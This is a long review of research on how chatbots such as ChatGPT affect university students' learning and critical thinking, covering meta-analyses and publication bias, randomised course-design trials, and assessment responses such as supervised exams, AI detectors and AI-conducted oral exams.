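Many reviewers pool results from work students did with AI and work they did without it. Suppose six equally weighted studies follow business students who practise case analysis with a chatbot. In four of them, the students also write the final report with the chatbot and score 0.9 SD above a comparison group. In the other two, they take a final exam without it and score 0.1 SD below the comparison group. The pooled average is (4 × 0.9 + 2 × −0.1) ÷ 6, or about +0.57 SD.

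A dean who saw that average might conclude that chatbots teach case analysis well, although both studies that tested students without a chatbot found a small loss. The average also understates how much better the assisted reports were. If two more teams ran assisted studies and got the same result as the first four, the average would rise to 0.65, with no new evidence about what students can do without a chatbot.

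The gap can be just as wide within one real experiment. Contractor and Reyes describe a coding study in which learners with AI were 1.67 SD ahead during training but 0.05 SD behind on an unaided test straight afterwards. A reviewer could count this study as a huge success or as no effect, depending on which figure they recorded.

In some of the pooled studies, the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT during the final test, but this is less common than critics sometimes imply. Lawson and colleagues examined 63 comparisons from Deng's review and found that 48 measured learning directly instead of relying on students' opinions. Seven of those 48 had this problem, including one in which students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated by hand. In Wang and Fan's review, it was eight out of 36. If the 48 comparisons from Deng's review were equally weighted and averaged 0.70 SD,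 removing the seven would lower the average only to about 0.56, even if those seven had shown gains of 1.5 SD, so something else must explain most of the large averages.

### Control groups that got less teaching

Weidlich and colleagues (2025) critiqued Deng's review. According to Lawson's summary, they ask whether a study describes precisely what students did with ChatGPT, whether the control group is a meaningful comparison, and whether the test is a valid measure of learning. The control group can be a poor comparison even when students take the final test without help. For example, if a lecturer gives one class weekly ChatGPT feedback on its case analyses and gives the other class no feedback, the first class may do better because it received feedback, regardless of the source.

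Lawson and colleagues, whose team includes Weidlich, checked whether the ChatGPT and control groups were taught with similar methods in the 63 comparisons from Deng's review. The methods were clearly similar in only 11 comparisons. They clearly differed in 19, and in 18 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. The papers gave too little information to judge the other 33. In 20 comparisons, the original researchers described the control group with little more than a label.

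Among the 41 comparisons with a direct, unaided measure of learning, the ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 and significantly worse in two. Lawson and colleagues then checked which studies had matched the groups on teaching methods, practice for the test and study time. Of the 29 comparisons with a significant difference, only two had definitely done so, and the ChatGPT group did better in one and worse in the other.

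A study that leaves out information may still be sound, though. If Lawson and colleagues give every unclear case the benefit of the doubt, 43 of the 63 comparisons pass. The judgements were also hard to make. In an early round, pairs of coders agreed only 60% of the time, and the team had to revise its categories.

Whether a matched control group is the right one depends on the question. Researchers who want to know whether ChatGPT gives better feedback than a teacher need a control group that gets feedback from a teacher. But a university deciding whether to allow ChatGPT usually has no plan to hire tutors for the students who go without it, so it needs to compare students who use the chatbot with students who get nothing in its place. Contractor and Reyes left studies that compared AI with human tutoring or structured hints out of their meta-analysis, though Lawson's team would tend to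 prefer that kind of comparison.

### Studies that never reach print

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals publish positive results more readily than disappointing ones. It distorts findings most when studies are small. With 20 students in each of two groups, the gap between them must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant gains, every published study of that size would show a gain at least that large, even if ChatGPT had no effect.

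Statisticians look for publication bias by comparing small studies with large ones. Without bias, the results of small studies should scatter on both sides of the average, so a shortage of small studies with poor results suggests that some went unpublished. When researchers reanalysed Wang and Fan's data and adjusted for this bias, the evidence for all three benefits disappeared.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues did the same on a much larger scale, with 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. Adjusting for publication bias cut the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.323. The results varied so much that a new study could be expected to find an effect anywhere between −1.5 and +1.9 SD, which is too wide a range for a lecturer to plan a course around. The analysis covers AI in general, including studies from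 before 2023, but they found no substantial difference between older and newer studies.

These corrections are also estimates. Small studies may show larger gains for a good reason, such as closer supervision. Yu and colleagues found larger effects in classes of fewer than 50, and it is hard to tell whether this reflects better teaching or missing studies. Not every collection of studies shows publication bias. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of AI and mathematics learning, puts the probability of such bias at 27%. After allowing for that possibility, its average effect is 0.50 SD, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.72. However, mathematics is very different from essay writing, and studies can have poor control groups even when there is no publication bias.

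### Stricter pools, smaller effects

In the July version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes pooled 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. They included only studies of students that had at least 50 participants, a control group without AI and a test taken without AI. The average gain was 0.18 SD, about a fifth of Wang and Fan's figure.

Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies of learning to program, four of them in schools. They found an average gain of 0.14 SD, which they could not distinguish from zero. Of the factors they examined, whether students could use AI in the exam explained the most variation.

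| Review | What it pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---:|
| Yu and colleagues | University students' achievement with ChatGPT | 0.96 SD |
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 studies, learning performance | 0.87 SD |
| Deng and colleagues | 62 studies, overall effect | 0.70 SD |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 results on AI and learning, adjusted for publication bias | 0.20 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 13 randomised experiments, unaided tests only | 0.18 SD |
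| Maier and colleagues | 10 studies of programming students | 0.14 SD |

Contractor and Reyes' average is the most relevant to unaided performance, but it combines very different uses of AI. At one end, the Turkish pupils in Bastani's experiment who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 ended up 0.19 SD behind. At the other, Contractor and Reyes report that among 187 dental students in Wuhan who practised operative skills for a week with instructional videos, those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher on a virtual-reality test. Neither result helps much in predicting what happens when a student has a chatbot draft a case analysis. Most of the 13 experiments tested knowledge or skills in subjects such as medicine, coding and mathematics, so the average does not estimate the effect on critical thinking.

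The list of studies also appears to leave out Barcaui's experiment with Brazilian business students, which seems to meet the criteria. Adding its result of −0.68 SD as one more equally weighted estimate would lower the average from 0.18 to about 0.14. That wouldn't overturn the pooled result, but adding a few more studies with similar results would.

### Reviews that do not calculate an average

Some reviews describe patterns instead of pooling numbers. For example, Zhai and colleagues reviewed over-reliance in 2024, but their review is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before Barcaui, Lira and colleagues, or Contractor and Reyes reported their experiments.

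Li, Cui and Hagedorn (2026) reviewed 67 studies of ChatGPT in higher education. Miltenoff summarises their findings in *ChatGPT and the Cognitive Trade-Off Between Critical and Creative Thinking*. Students using ChatGPT with little guidance often produced ideas faster but accepted its answers without enough scrutiny. The best results came from courses where students had to criticise AI output, compare alternatives, check information and justify their decisions.

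This fits the Bocconi experiment, in which students trained in causal reasoning made better use of ChatGPT. But a pattern across 67 studies can't establish that the guidance caused the difference, because courses with more guidance may also have had more enthusiastic teachers, different students or easier tests. Toha and Bernroider (2026) note in *Cognitive Crutch or Cognitive Coach?*, their review of AI and critical thinking in higher education, that researchers rarely measure directly whether students verify AI output or how well their trust in it matches its accuracy.

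Walker, Fesler and colleagues were more selective in a November 2026 review from Stanford University. They judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers in a repository on AI in education could support strong claims about cause and effect. The rest include descriptive studies and reviews that never tried to test causes. Among the newest papers, 201 were randomised experiments or similar designs. The researchers used a language model to help choose 97 of these for closer reading, and accepted 32.

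The review makes recommendations about school pupils and their teachers, although most of the newly accepted studies took place in colleges and universities. Walker and colleagues conclude that using AI for augmentation is more likely to help students learn than using it for automation, but neither helps consistently. They also found that AI often makes learning more enjoyable for students without increasing how much they learn.

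Even this selection contains weak evidence. Walker and colleagues cite Kosmyna's EEG experiment as showing that undergraduates who had used AI did worse without it, but that conclusion depends on a fourth session with 18 people. The American studies in which they report lasting learning gains held follow-up tests three days to a week later, much too soon to show the effects of a semester of AI drafting.

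## Course designs that change how students use AI

To find out whether guiding students' use of AI improves their learning, researchers have to vary only the guidance and then test students without AI. The best evidence of this kind comes from an econometrics course in Chile.

### Emails before an econometrics exam

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials from the second semester of 2025. Gallegos had built a version of ChatGPT for the course, based on lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters. All students could open it from the course website, so the trials varied only the emails students received about it.

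Before the midterm, a third of the students received three emails promoting the assistant, with a link, a sample question and a short video. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly regrouped the students and sent half of them three emails with prompts to paste into the assistant.

The first prompt set the assistant up as a tutor that would not give the final answer. It would ask three diagnostic questions, lead the student through the material by having them complete each step, then set a similar exercise and correct the student's attempt. The second prompt was for five exam-style questions without solutions. The student would answer them one by one, get a two-line explanation of any mistake, and try a variation. With the third prompt, the assistant solved an exercise and then checked its own solution, listing common mistakes and pointing out what might be wrong. Students could just read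 this, without working out answers as the first two prompts required.

| | Promotion before the midterm | Guidance before the final |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students analysed | 303 | 289 |
| Used the assistant, without the emails | 51% | 49% |
| Effect of the emails on use | +11 points | +11 points |
| Exam score out of 100, without the emails | 40.9 | 54.2 |
| Effect of the emails on the score | +0.7 (0.05 SD) | +3.5 (0.22 SD) |

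Guidance also raised the share of students who passed the final exam by 13 percentage points, from 65%. The gains came from questions that required written reasoning. Among the 194 business students, whose exam had both open and multiple-choice questions, guidance added 5.0 points on the open questions and only 0.4 on the multiple-choice ones. The exams were on paper, so students presumably worked without AI, though Gallegos doesn't say so explicitly.

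About 35% of the students who were not supposed to get the guidance saw it anyway, often because classmates passed it on. After adjusting for this, Gallegos estimates a gain of 0.39 SD for students who saw the guidance because of the trial.

The two trials don't establish the paper's conclusion that guiding students matters more than getting them to adopt the tool. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.41 SD for guidance and from −0.17 to 0.28 SD for promotion. The two estimates differ by about 0.17 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The final exam also mattered more, because students had to pass the course to enter the master's stage of their degree.

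The guidance emails may also have helped for a reason unrelated to AI. The team that coordinates the course sent them two days before an exam, and they named specific topics to practise, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes. Students could easily have taken these as hints about the exam. Sending the comparison group the same topics without the prompts would have been a fairer test.

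It is also unclear how much the emails changed the way students used the assistant. The share who said they used it largely as a tutor rose by 10 points, from 62%. But only 49% of the comparison group said they had used the assistant at all, so about 14% must have been describing a tool they hadn't used. They may have been thinking of chatbots in general.

Even so, the trial was randomised and used a real exam, and the guidance cost almost nothing. In J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, Gallegos warns that the results may not apply to other subjects or students. A tutor can ask a student to complete the next step of an econometrics problem, but there is often no obvious next step when analysing a struggling furniture retailer.

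### Having to give a reason

In another randomised trial, reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on an American data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for testing a claim about teaching. GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions for improving each draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions were to use an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, use an irrelevant source of data, draw an illogical conclusion from possible results, and move the hypothesis behind a long introduction.

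One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to give a short written reason for each decision. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. The requirement therefore made students better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious.

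Still, 41% is a high rate of over-reliance, and many students gave weak reasons for their decisions. Some accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some welcomed the fake references, reasoning that more evidence is always good. Others rightly rejected every flawed suggestion, but their comment each time was "Not really necessary", which is weak evidence that they had found the flaw.

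Perhaps the requirement worked mainly by slowing students down. Students who didn't accept everything typically took about five minutes when they had to give reasons and two minutes when they didn't have to. Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the extra time or the reasoning made the difference. A third group that had to wait before clicking would have helped separate the two.

The trial had no follow-up test, so it doesn't show whether these students would be more careful with an ordinary chatbot a week later. They also did the exercise in class, but a student working at home could have a chatbot write all eight reasons.

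### Permission with guidance

Whole-course comparisons cover a longer period but provide weaker evidence. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two sections of an antitrust economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The same lecturer taught both, with the same slides, homework and exams. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use AI if they disclosed it, and spent half of the first lecture learning to use it for brainstorming, revising and summarising. The 28 students in the morning section could not use AI as a substitute for their own work, and spent the same amount of time on studying without it.

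Both sections took two midterms on paper, without notes or AI. After adjustment for earlier grades and background, the AI section scored 1.6 points higher on the first and 2.0 points lower on the second. With so few students, the true effect could be several points in either direction. Rojas and colleagues suspect that students in both sections used AI for their homework essays. If so, the study mostly tested the effect of permission and guidance rather than AI use.

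The AI section scored 15 to 23 points higher, depending on the adjustments, on questions that students answered electronically during class. The researchers take this as a sign of greater engagement. But students in that section also reported better attendance, which may partly explain the higher scores. The researchers didn't assign students to sections at random, and half of the morning section had transferred from another college, compared with about a quarter of the afternoon section.

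Students in the AI section reported spending fewer hours on the course outside class. Learning as much in less time would be a clear benefit, but the exam comparison is too imprecise to confirm that they did. By the end of the semester, they were also more likely to say that in their other courses they caught AI's mistakes and modified its output. Those differences could be due to chance, and a semester of hearing what good AI use looks like may have influenced their answers.

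In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) checked chat logs from a four-week summer statistics course at the University of Tehran to see how students used AI. After the first week, some of the fifty students practised without AI, some used it freely, and some got training and weekly reminders to follow six rules, such as asking for reasoning instead of answers and checking the output. The trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules, compared with 2.4 among those who used AI freely, so the training made a modest difference.

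| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Free use | Guided use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last practice assignment, with AI if allowed | 52 | 66 | 52 |
| Last quiz, without AI | 50 | 57 | 73 |
| Final exam two weeks later, without AI | 56 | 56 | 70 |

Free users did best in practice but not on the quiz, as the theory of offloading would predict. But the scores come from only 37 students, and the differences on the final exam could be due to chance. The researchers did not assign students at random, and they moved four to another group based on how they used the AI. Students who ask for hints without being told to, or who follow advice when they get it, may be more conscientious and do better anyway.

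A University of Southern California survey of 1,000 American college students has the same problem. *AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025) reports that most used AI to get quick answers, but those whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were significantly more likely to use it to learn. Encouragement may have made the difference, or keen students may be more likely to notice and remember it.

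### Five steps for one question

Gerlich, whose survey linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, tested a possible remedy in *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025). The 150 participants in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom ranged from school pupils to working professionals. They wrote about the advantages and disadvantages of democracy three times: alone, with ChatGPT, and with ChatGPT after learning a five-step method:

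1. Think about the question and sketch some arguments without AI.
2. Use ChatGPT only to look up facts and background.
3. Write the argument without copying ChatGPT's text.
4. Ask ChatGPT for missing points and counterarguments.
5. Revise the argument.

Three experts marked the texts out of 30 without knowing how each had been written. The average marks were 18.4 for writing alone, 20.9 with ChatGPT and 26.2 with the five steps. According to the abstract, unguided AI use did not improve reasoning, although these scores show a statistically significant gain of about 2.6 points.

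Participants wrote all three answers to the same question in little more than an hour. The paper says in one place that the order varied from person to person, and in another that everyone wrote alone first and used the five steps last. If everyone used the five steps last, practice could explain much of the improvement. Varying the order would help, but people who learned the five steps early would still know them when they wrote their next answer.

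The high scores also measure assisted performance. ChatGPT supplied counterarguments in the fourth step, and the experts gave marks for recognising counterarguments. Participants did not answer a new question on their own afterwards. During the guided task, supervisors watched participants' screens and stepped in if anyone asked ChatGPT to do the arguing, which a lecturer with 200 students could not do.

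### Writing first or asking first

Many lecturers use the first of Gerlich's steps and have students take a position before they open a chatbot. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested the timing by comparing people who had AI access early, late, throughout or not at all while writing an essay from a set of documents. When people had enough time, essays by those with late access came closest to or exceeded the quality of essays written without AI, while early and continuous access tended to make essays worse. Under time pressure, people with early or continuous access wrote the best essays, and late access helped very little.

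Most people with access from the start used the AI to summarise or clarify the documents rather than to do the task for them, so even this fairly careful use may have led them to think less about the material later.

If the result holds for coursework, a write-first rule will help least when a student starts the night before the deadline. Lecturers could avoid this by having students write their first position in class, a week or two before the report is due.

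Students who consult AI first may be trying to learn rather than avoid work. In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), students who mainly wanted to learn described using AI heavily to explore a topic and then less and less as they wrote. One used a search engine to check its suggestions against other sources. A strict write-first rule would stop these students from using AI when they find it most useful, so a lecturer might require only a rough position before they explore.

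Lecturers could also limit how much AI students use. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), average grades for people with limited, unlimited and no access were within one percentage point of each other. People with limited access concentrated on major revisions, while those with unlimited access made more small mechanical changes. In the limited group, 62.5% would have been willing to submit the essay as their own work, compared with 25% in the unlimited group. Those percentages would fit groups of only eight people, so the result needs repeating.

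### Arguing with the chatbot

Students can also practise critical thinking by criticising a chatbot's text. In the exercise at Luleå, Adewumi and colleagues had students choose from four statements for the chatbot to defend. One was the claim that a statistically non-significant result indicates "no difference", a well-known mistake that gave students who chose it a flaw to find. But the students had six days to write their replies, and the researchers could not reliably check whether they had used AI. Two detectors' results for the same texts differed by an average of 26 percentage points.

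At George Mason University, students had to find and correct mistakes in AI answers. *Pilot Study on Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education Classrooms* (Lamberti, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) compared six students who first watched a short video lesson about AI output with four who did not. The six did better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out students who never submitted the assignment, and they call the evidence weak.

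Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, tried a more ambitious course design with 14 students in a semester-long statistics course. The students first thought about a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, and then reported what had changed in their thinking. The instructors set ChatGPT up to ask questions. They collected the chat logs and gave about five marks per assignment for how well students had worked with the AI.

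At the end of the semester, students were more confident about every statistical skill on the questionnaire, but their Watson-Glaser scores did not change reliably. The average fell from the 44th to the 37th percentile for drawing conclusions, stayed at the 36th for evaluating arguments, and rose from the 33rd to the 37th for recognising assumptions. With 14 students and no comparison group, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

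In the chat logs, 37% of the students' 442 prompts described the assignment and 22% asked for general improvements. Only 11.5% involved what the researchers classed as higher-order thinking, and this share did not rise steadily over the semester. Despite the instructions, reminders and marks, most students still used the AI to check their work rather than as a thinking partner.

### Tools that make students work

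Lecturers can give students a tool that withholds answers, rather than relying on instructions. The trial evidence for this comes mainly from the mathematics experiment with Turkish secondary pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that such safeguards largely removed the harm to pupils' later unaided work.

One college example is Macro Buddy, an economics tutor that responds with questions. The Laconia Daily Sun described a comparison of four groups of students. By the third exam, students who studied alone with Macro Buddy scored higher than those who studied alone without it, and those who combined it with group discussion scored highest. But the groups were separate class sections, so other differences may have contributed.

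*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) reports that a prompt alone does not reliably stop a chatbot from giving the answer to a frustrated student who keeps asking. Pisan's programming tutor therefore uses a separate program to limit how much help it gives, on an eight-level scale. Another part removes solution code, and a second AI model checks risky replies. Answers would be harder to withhold for essays. If the assignment is to recommend which shops to close, for example, a hint about which ones can contain the whole recommendation.

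Even if a course's AI tool works perfectly, students can open another one. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), seven of the 30 programming students (23%) who had one version of a question-asking assistant also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance. A second question-asking version, which could not see the programming problem, took students about 11 messages per problem, compared with four or five in the other groups. Students are likely to bypass a tutor's guiding questions when they want a direct answer, according to *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026). Someone who has been stuck for hours may have good reason to do this.

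*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) describes a cybersecurity course in which 57% of students who gave their opinion of an AI tutor had stopped using it or cut down during the semester. Most also rated it worse than human teaching assistants, so its quality, rather than a wish to avoid work, may explain the decline. USC's writing tool, ABE, takes students through tasks such as strengthening an argument and exploring counterarguments. Students told the researchers that they used it to improve their writing, not to generate complete drafts, though students who want a complete draft can get one elsewhere.

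But students don't always avoid harder work. Those who received Gallegos's tutor prompts rated the assistant 0.38 SD more useful than the comparison group did, even though two of the three prompts made them answer questions. They had a good reason to want practice, since an important exam was two days away.

Students in that position may not need a tool that withholds answers. In a laboratory experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 334 university students prepared for an economics exam that offered rewards, using either a textbook alone or a textbook with one of two kinds of access to an AI tutor. According to 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, unrestricted access improved their learning. Similarly, in the picture-copying experiments, people who were forced to offload remembered almost as much as others if they knew a test was coming. Students are probably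 most likely to avoid demanding tools when all they need is a finished document.

### The furniture case, redesigned

In the original assignment, a student could paste the case into a chatbot, lightly edit its draft and submit it. The version below keeps the case and the 1,500-word report, but students must make several decisions themselves before they write it.

| Step | What the student does | Evidence |
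|---|---|---|
| 1. Take a position | Reads the case in class and writes half a page by hand on what went wrong, what the board should do and which two figures matter most | Mostly theory, including the generation effect; a direct test favoured late AI access when people had enough time |
| 2. Fill the gaps | Uses a tutor prompt from the lecturer to learn about unfamiliar parts of the case, such as leases | Randomised trial with a paper exam, but in econometrics (Gallegos) |
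| 3. Judge suggestions | Accepts or rejects eight AI suggestions, some of them flawed, and gives a reason each time | Randomised trial on students' own writing, without a later test (Tao and colleagues) |
| 4. Test the plan | Explains why the plan should work and when it would fail | Randomised trial of training in causal reasoning at Bocconi, on assisted work only |
| 5. Argue against it | Writes the best case against the recommendation without AI | Theory; the Luleå exercise had no comparison class |
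| 6. Write the report | Writes the final version and notes what has changed since step 1 | Theory; a similar routine did not raise test scores in the small pilot by Zahra and colleagues |

For the second step, the prompt could instruct the chatbot to ask three questions about the accounts before explaining anything, have the student estimate the cost of closing a shop, and avoid recommending a strategy. This version adapts the first econometrics prompt to a case without a single right answer, but it is untested.

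In the third step, the lecturer should require each reason to cite a figure or page from the case, because so many students in the data science course wrote empty reasons. If the chatbot suggests closing ten shops to save £4 million a year, for example, a student could not just write "Good saving". An acceptable reason would be "Reject, because breaking the leases would cost £9 million and the plan leaves this out", which the lecturer could check in seconds.

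Nobody has tested the six steps together, and students could use a chatbot for most of the work they do at home. Using all six steps also takes more of everyone's time. A lecturer who can make only one change should probably choose the third step and do it in class, since it has worked with students' own writing and took them only about three extra minutes.

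## Assessment practices and what is known of their effects

Students could use a chatbot to do much of the redesigned furniture assignment, as they could for almost anything they write at home. In August 2026, MIT's committee on AI in teaching reported that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and code. Teachers can therefore learn less about a student from a good take-home report than they used to.

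Online participation is just as vulnerable to AI. 孙 describes an article in *Nature* about Yan Lixiang, an education researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who found that an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) could complete every assignment in an online course, answer the questions and join the discussions. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* warns that web browsers with built-in agents may also be able to complete assignments on a course website without the student.

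### Measuring ability and giving students a reason to think

Lecturers use assessments to find out what students can do and to give them a reason to think. A practice can serve one purpose and fail at the other. A surprise exam might measure unaided ability well, but students would not have studied for it. A reflective diary that no one reads might make a conscientious student think, but the lecturer would learn nothing from it.

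*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 41 research and sector sources and 55 policy documents. It describes a study by Brattli, Utne and Lynch that is relevant to the first purpose. In the study, a compulsory undergraduate course replaced a take-home exam that permitted AI with a supervised exam, but kept the same content, grading and examiner. The failure rate was between 2.1% and 5.7% from 2021 to 2024, and 18.4% in 2025.

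Many weak students clearly passed the take-home exam, but AI can't be the whole reason. Few students failed in 2021 either, before ChatGPT existed, perhaps because they could use their notes, take their time or help each other. Brattli and colleagues treat the result as an association because other things changed along with the exam format. The study measured failures, so it can't show whether the supervised exam made students think harder beforehand.

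Ansari divides changes to assessment into "friction" and "assurance". Friction makes it harder to get a good answer from AI, for instance by requiring local data or material from last week's class. Assurance means checking directly what the student can do, under supervision or in conversation. Friction becomes less effective as models improve. A lecturer could replace the furniture case with a shop near the campus, but a student could upload the shop's accounts and photos of its price tags.

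Realistic assignments have the same weakness. Ansari cites an experiment at two British universities in which markers could not reliably tell which work involved AI, however closely the task resembled professional work. Such tasks may still be worth setting because students find them interesting, which could give students a reason to think.

### Rules that students can ignore

Many universities now tell students how much AI they may use. The AI Assessment Scale, which Perkins, Furze and colleagues published in 2024, lets lecturers set a level for each assignment, from no AI to full use. Of the 55 policy documents in Ansari's sample, 31 define broadly similar categories. The sample leans towards Britain and includes some publishers' rules for authors, so the share among universities worldwide could be quite different.

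MIT's committee offers lecturers a menu of four policies. The table applies them to the original furniture report, which students write at home.

| Policy | What it would mean for the report | What the lecturer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | AI may write all of it | There is no limit to enforce |
| Support only | AI may explain leases or suggest edits, but may not write the analysis | Very little without questioning the student |
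| Required use | Students use a named tool in a set way and hand in the record | Whether the record is complete, but not whether they also used another tool |
| No AI | Students do everything without it | Very little unless they write under supervision |

The committee considers a ban on AI outside class almost impossible to enforce. It expects the support-only policy to suit many courses, but warns that people disagree about what counts as "support", for example whether an AI-written outline does. The menu is optional. In *AI use policy and resources for instructors*, Levy (2026), the chair of MIT's faculty, told colleagues that MIT had no university-wide requirements for AI policies in autumn 2026.

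Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that rules about AI use, such as scales and traffic lights, can't protect an assessment's validity, meaning whether the mark reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. They call such rules "discursive" changes. According to Duke Kunshan University's summary, a discursive change works only if students know the rule, understand it and choose to follow it. Telling students to use AI only for explanations is one example. A "structural" change alters the task itself, for example by having students write an assignment's recommendation in a supervised room, so that it doesn't depend on their choosing to follow a rule. Western Carolina University's *Rethinking Assignment Design in the Age of GenAI* (2026) accepts the argument but still calls scales and traffic lights helpful first steps because they give staff and students a shared language.

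Carrigan (2026) defends the rules more strongly, arguing that clear expectations start conversations about AI, let norms develop, and allow universities to pursue misconduct more precisely. Corbin and colleagues object that lecturers could spend the same time redesigning assessments.

Both sides have a point because they have different purposes in mind. Most AI users in the Edinburgh Napier survey said they would obey a ban, so a rule with a good explanation may well lead many students to do their own thinking. But the lecturer can't tell which students followed the rule, and those who did are penalised for their honesty if the others get better marks.

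Low disclosure rates do not show how many students hide their AI use. At one British business school, 74% of students did not complete the compulsory AI declaration on their coursework, according to a study that Ansari cites, but some of them may have had nothing to declare. In a small survey at a Brazilian law faculty, 71% of 94 students said they did not indicate AI use in their work, but only about 65% reported using AI, so the 71% must include some non-users.

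A longer declaration could at least prompt students to think about which parts of the work they gave to AI. MIT's committee suggests having them reflect on whether AI helped their understanding. This takes little effort, but students can also use a chatbot to write the reflection.

### Detectors as enforcement

A university could try to enforce its rules with AI detectors, but these have problems beyond their error rates. MIT's committee accepts that some detectors are reasonably accurate on text written entirely by AI, but thinks they are unlikely to detect when a student used AI to make an outline or edit a section. It also expects an arms race between detectors and "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get it past a detector but do nothing to improve the student's thinking.

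A student's risk of being falsely accused grows with each essay submitted. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 essays without ever using AI has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, chance of at least one false flag. But the errors probably fall repeatedly on students whose style the detector mistakes for AI, so fewer students would be accused, but some would be accused several times. The committee is particularly worried about non-native English speakers and neurodivergent students, and warns that policing damages trust between students and lecturers.

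Universities increasingly avoid AI detectors. Of the 23 documents in Ansari's sample that take a position on them, 16 reject them and only one, from United Arab Emirates University, requires them. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's output as sufficient evidence. If a lecturer has to talk to a student before accusing them, it may be fairer to talk to every student about their work from the start.

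### Writing under supervision

Supervised writing is the simplest way to find out what students can do alone. MIT's committee prefers ordinary in-person exams to "lockdown" browsers, which block other resources on the student's computer. It says the current browsers are buggy and feel like surveillance. A supervised exam on a new case would show whether a student can find the problem in a retailer's accounts, provided the questions require analysis and not just memory.

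The committee nevertheless warns against giving timed exams too much weight. Students have little time to deliberate in an exam, and they have less incentive to work hard on long assignments when those assignments count for less. Suppose the furniture report counts for 70% of the course grade and the exam for 30%. Ten extra marks on the report then add seven points to the final grade. If the lecturer reduces the report's weight to 20%, the same ten marks add only two points, and a busy student may decide not to spend another evening on the accounts.

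But this argument assumes that students earn the report's marks by thinking. A 70% weight gives a student who has AI write the report a strong incentive to get a better AI draft. A supervised exam gives the same student a reason to understand the case, as long as the student knows about the exam in advance. The picture-copying experiments are weak evidence that announcing a test helps, though only for memory.

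Supervised work doesn't have to be rushed. Several MIT instructors asked for rooms where students could work on extended assignments with paper or AI-free computers. Students could work on the furniture case there over three two-hour sessions, which would give them time to change their minds. They could still consult a chatbot between sessions and memorise its argument. The university would also have to find the rooms and pay people to staff them.

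Exams also have fairness problems. Ansari notes that timed formats can exclude students who perform badly under pressure, and any in-class format can disadvantage non-native speakers and students who need adjustments. Extra time or another format would reduce the problem but add some administrative work.

MIT's committee opposes limits on the number of top grades because it believes competition for them would make students more tempted to cut corners with AI. Harvard plans to cap A grades for undergraduates from autumn 2027, according to Higher Ed Dive. If the committee is right, AI use should then rise more in Harvard's unsupervised coursework than in unsupervised coursework at similar universities without a cap.

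### Asking students about their work

An oral examiner can ask why a student rejected one option and what would change the student's recommendation. Two lecturers at New York University's business school began using oral exams after noticing that many students who had submitted thoughtful project analyses could not explain a single decision in them. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports that the gap between the written work and the spoken answers was too consistent to be put down to nerves.

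An oral exam is better evidence of understanding than of authorship. A student could have a chatbot write the report, study it, and answer well. That may not matter much, because the exam gives the student a reason to work through the argument. But the examiner would have to ask about an unfamiliar case to find out whether the student can build an argument from scratch.

Oral exams can also be unfair. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some students find them stressful, particularly if they have never taken one. Ansari warns that improvised questions give inconsistent evidence, and that oral exams, like the AI detectors they replace, can disadvantage non-native speakers. Examiners can make the evidence more consistent by preparing questions that match the course goals. A supervised written scenario could test the reasoning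 of students who can't show it fairly in speech.

The usual objection to oral exams is the staff time they take. *The Conversational Exam* (Barba and Stegner, 2026) describes examining 58 engineering students at George Washington University in small groups over two days. The students wrote code live and explained their reasoning, and could use documentation and, under supervision, AI. At that rate, a class of 200 would take about seven days.

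Ipeirotis and Rizakos had AI conduct the exams instead. One voice agent checked each student's identity, a second asked about the student's own project, and a third discussed a case from the course. The exams averaged 22 minutes for the 36 students in the first class and 30 minutes for the 37 in the second. Three AI models then marked each transcript on five criteria, read each other's marks and reasons, and revised their own.

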